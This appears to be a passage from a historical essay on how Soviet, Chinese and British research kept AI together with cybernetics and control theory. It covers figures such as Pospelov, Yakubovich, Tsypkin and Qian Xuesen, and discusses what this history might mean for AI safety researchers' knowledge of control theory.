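AI belonged to this large field at first. In *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964), the CIA reported that the Council for Cybernetics directed the research, which included pattern recognition, machine learning, planning and models of the brain. Some of the learning models used automatic control theory. The agency judged Soviet work about as advanced as American work. It probably overrated Soviet equipment, since Gerovitch shows that CIA analysts greatly overestimated Soviet plans for computer networks. The Moscow institute responsible for computerising economic planning received its first computer in 1967 and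 had to install it in a local high school.

The CIA also described a conference of about 1,000 specialists in Moscow in June 1962, where Soviet scientists had an argument similar to the one between Wiener and Samuel. The physiologist Pyotr Anokhin said that a machine could only solve problems people set, using procedures people had given it. Viktor Glushkov, a leading Ukrainian cybernetician, and the control theorist Aleksandr Feldbaum replied that machines solving a complicated problem could already set themselves further problems. Glushkov thought that a machine could be smarter than one person or even a group, but not smarter than human society as a whole. Both sides worked within cybernetics, so belonging to the field did not determine their views on machines with goals.

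AI received its own official bodies in the 1970s. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, traces them through the Academy's archives:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1973 | The Academy creates a council on AI within its Committee on Systems Analysis |
| 1974 | The Council for Cybernetics gains an AI section |
| 1986–87 | The section becomes a separate Council for Artificial Intelligence, grouped with computer engineering |
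| 1989 | Researchers found the Soviet Association for AI |

Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, headed both 1970s bodies. AI was therefore formally part of cybernetics until the late 1980s, which by Newell's dating was about 20 years longer than in the United States.

The best-known Soviet AI programme was the "situational management" of Dmitry Pospelov, a namesake of Germogen. The Russian word for management also means control, but his approach differed from Kalman's control theory. He wanted to help people run a seaport or a city, where nobody can write down equations for the whole system or state a single purpose to optimise. His models used verbal values such as "very far" and "quite far", and he drew on linguistics, psychology and the analysis of fairy tales.

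Dmitry Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin also criticised Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. They compared it to an animal in a maze, choosing among paths that someone else had laid out. They wanted a machine that would first build the maze from its own model of the world. They objected to how American symbolic AI represented problems, but did not propose replacing symbolic AI with the mathematics of feedback.

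Kirtchik found that the Academy's AI bodies also kept their distance from pattern recognition and statistics. Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and Mark Aizerman, who did some of the most important Soviet work on machine learning, did not belong to these bodies. The Academy classed such research as "adaptive systems" and "bionics". Members of the AI programme even classed Kaissa, the Soviet program that became world computer chess champion, as operations research, because it did not imitate how people think. AI researchers in London had drawn a similar boundary in 1971, when they turned away papers on pure pattern recognition. Because the boundary also appeared in a country where AI was still officially part of cybernetics, it is harder to blame on McCarthy's choice of name.

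Working in cybernetics did not lead Germogen Pospelov to Wiener's view of the danger either. He wrote in 1985 that a machine has no intellect of its own, so a computer chess tournament is really a tournament between programmers. Samuel had made much the same argument to Wiener in 1960.

### Machine learning in the control institutes

The people whom the AI bodies left out are better evidence that keeping the fields together helps. In *Early History of Machine Learning*, Fradkov (2020) places Aizerman, Vapnik and Chervonenkis at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, and another group under Vladimir Yakubovich at Leningrad State University. Fradkov, a control theorist who worked on learning systems in the 1960s, wants the two fields to move closer again, but his examples do show control researchers using the same mathematics for both.

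Yakubovich's method, which he published in 1965 and 1966, started with recognition. Each training example sets a condition that the machine's weights must meet. If the weights already meet it, the machine leaves them alone, and if not, it moves them just far enough. A controller can learn about its plant in the same way. Suppose that the next error is x + bu, where u is the correction and the controller does not know b:

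1. The controller guesses that b is 1. It applies a correction of −2 to an error of 5, so it expects an error of 3.
2. The actual error is 1. If the controller tolerates prediction errors of up to 0.5, then b must be between 1.75 and 2.25.
3. It raises its estimate to 1.75, the nearest value that fits, and keeps it for as long as its predictions stay within 0.5.

By 1972 Yakubovich had applied his method to adaptive control. Fradkov and Shepeljavyi, in *The history of cybernetics and artificial intelligence*, also credit his school with work on intelligent robots. His idea had moved from pattern recognition to control in about seven years, whereas researchers in the West took 30 years to combine Samuel's learning program with Bellman's mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two cases involve different problems. But Yakubovich's group worked on both pattern recognition and control,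 so he did not need to discover another community's literature.

Yakov Tsypkin went further and treated adaptation and learning as one problem of minimising the average loss from a system's mistakes. After each example, the system changes its weights by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that example. The steps have to shrink, or chance variations will keep disturbing the weights, but if they shrink too quickly, the weights may stop before they reach the best values. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both requirements. For example, a system that uses these steps to estimate a quantity from measurements of 4, 8 and 6 gets 4, then 6, then 6, which is the running average. Developers train today's neural networks with descendants of this procedure.

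Some Soviet researchers also studied learning from reward while most American AI researchers neglected it. Kirtchik describes the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin's theory of "learning automata", which influenced Dmitry Pospelov. The simplest such machine repeats an action after a reward and switches after a penalty. If action A brings a penalty 20% of the time and action B 60% of the time, it chooses A 75% of the time in the long run. With two states for each action, a reward makes the machine slower to switch, and it chooses A 90% of the time.

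Fradkov writes that adaptive control and machine learning were very close in their first few decades but have diverged since about 2000, as machine learning grew rapidly. Control theorists find machine learning hard to follow because it has so few rigorous proofs. Whatever advantage Soviet researchers once had, a student in Saint Petersburg who studies language models today will mostly read the same papers as a student in California.

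### Qian Xuesen and Chinese automation

The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, whose name appeared in English as Hsue-shen Tsien, wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* in California, where the American government kept him under partial house arrest on suspicion of communist sympathies. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, the book built on Wiener's and became one of the most cited theoretical works on automation. The United States let Qian go to China in 1955 in exchange for 11 captured pilots.

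According to Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022), Qian saw engineering cybernetics as a science that included all of control theory. Qian's book is mostly about stabilising servomechanisms, but Caltech, where he worked, notes that it also covers von Neumann's theory of controlling errors, which shows how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. For example, if three parts each fail independently 10% of the time and the machine goes with the majority, the machine fails only 2.8% of the time. The 2026 proposal to apply cybernetics to AI agents cites Qian for this idea.

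China also had institutions that could keep the subjects together. In 1956 the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded its Institute of Automation, which later became a major centre for AI research. Universities such as Tsinghua have automation departments whose staff work on both control and machine learning. A Chinese student can therefore reach AI through control theory more easily than a student in a typical American computer science department, though Chinese universities also teach AI in computer science departments.

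Qian's fame is a poor guide to what other Chinese researchers knew. Cao, Zhao and colleagues point out that histories of early AI in China have concentrated on a few elite scientists, such as Qian and Song Jian, while mid-level researchers made do with whatever information theory they understood. The Cultural Revolution also disrupted Chinese universities from 1966 to 1976, while American AI researchers were establishing their field. For China to be a good test, someone would have to find out what automation students learned about feedback and whether those who moved into AI safety still use it.

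### Britain's Ratio Club

British cyberneticians met from 1949 to 1958 at the Ratio Club, an informal dining club founded by the neurologist John Bates. It had about 20 members, including Ashby, MacKay, Uttley, the brain researcher Grey Walter, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. McCulloch gave the first talk, which disappointed the members.

The club had no students or laboratories, so Britain had no institute of cybernetics for AI researchers to leave. Its members mostly continued in their own professions. Horace Barlow studied vision as a physiologist, and John Westcott built up control engineering at Imperial College in London. Ashby moved to Illinois. MacKay, Uttley and Ashby spoke alongside Minsky and McCarthy at Teddington in 1958, the year the club stopped meeting. British AI then developed mainly in Edinburgh under Donald Michie. He had not been a member of the club, but his pole-balancing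 program dealt with a standard control problem.

In Britain, Turing and Good both belonged to the club, and both wrote early warnings about machines more intelligent than people. These warnings are weak evidence that cybernetics made a difference, because the two men had already worked together during the war and Good did not use the theory of stability. No school of British cybernetics survived to pass the warnings on to Bostrom. The club's example suggests that cybernetics could bring people who worried about intelligent machines into contact with control engineers without leading them to use control theory.

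### What researchers cite today

The available citation evidence is too limited to compare these countries. Nosrati and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 survey of control theory and language models, work at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, which was part of the Soviet Union until 1991. Yet the survey's history section runs from Wiener and Ashby through Dartmouth to American robots and mentions no Soviet researcher. Even in a former Soviet republic, engineers who know control theory well may tell the American version of its history. The proposal that cites Qian is by researchers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Shanghai. Neither paper is evidence about safety researchers in general, and researchers may have trained outside the country where they work.

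In 1964 the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak published the "heavy ball" method, which speeds up learning by adding part of the previous step to each new one. Fradkov reports that the paper had roughly 320 citations, 300 of them from the previous five years. Control researchers had known the method since the 1960s, so many machine-learning researchers probably learned of it, or at least began to credit it, about half a century late. But Fradkov doesn't break the citations down by country, and the citing papers may have nothing to do with safety.

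Language makes citations harder to interpret. In 1964 Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a way to separate two classes of objects with the widest possible margin, and Boris Kozinets of Leningrad published another method for the same problem. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's paper appeared in English translation and became famous, while Kozinets's is little known. Both papers came from the same country and tradition, so the split between AI and cybernetics cannot explain the difference. Translation can also make fields harder to tell apart. The usual Chinese word for cybernetics, *kongzhilun*, literally means "theory of control", so a search for cybernetics may find work on control theory, and vice versa.

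### Why the comparison is weak

Only Britain, the Soviet Union and China can be compared with the United States, and Britain hardly counts as a country that kept the fields together. Even if all three counted, chance alone would put their safety researchers ahead of the Americans in knowledge of control theory in all three countries one time in eight. The Soviet Union and China also differed from the United States in politics, wealth and access to computers. Germogen Pospelov estimated in 1986 that about 250 people worked on AI in the Soviet Union, while the United States probably had several thousand. If Russian safety researchers turned out to know little control theory, the cause could be the small size of Soviet AI research.

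These countries also did not develop AI independently. In 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia. More than 100 Americans attended, and McCarthy and Minsky were on its committee. Soviet specialists toured MIT and Stanford two years later. Vapnik had moved to the United States by the time he and Corinna Cortes published the version of his method that became standard, in 1995. Since then, researchers everywhere have adopted the same machine-learning methods and submitted papers to the same conferences. AI safety became a research field only after most of this had happened, so safety researchers in Moscow or Beijing may have inherited the American division of subjects along with the American methods.

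Soviet AI shared a name and a council with cybernetics, but its leading programme still turned to linguistics and psychology. This suggests that a shared name or council would not have been enough to keep AI researchers in touch with control theory. The example of Yakubovich's group suggests that sharing a laboratory and its problems matters more. Neither example can show whether the American split explains what safety researchers know today, because nobody has measured what safety researchers in the other countries know.

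A comparison within one country would be more informative. Chinese universities train AI researchers in both automation and computer science departments, often on the same campus. If safety researchers from the automation departments solved more problems about feedback, national politics and language could not explain the difference. Students who choose automation may already like control theory, so a good study would also have to compare what students in each department knew when they arrived.
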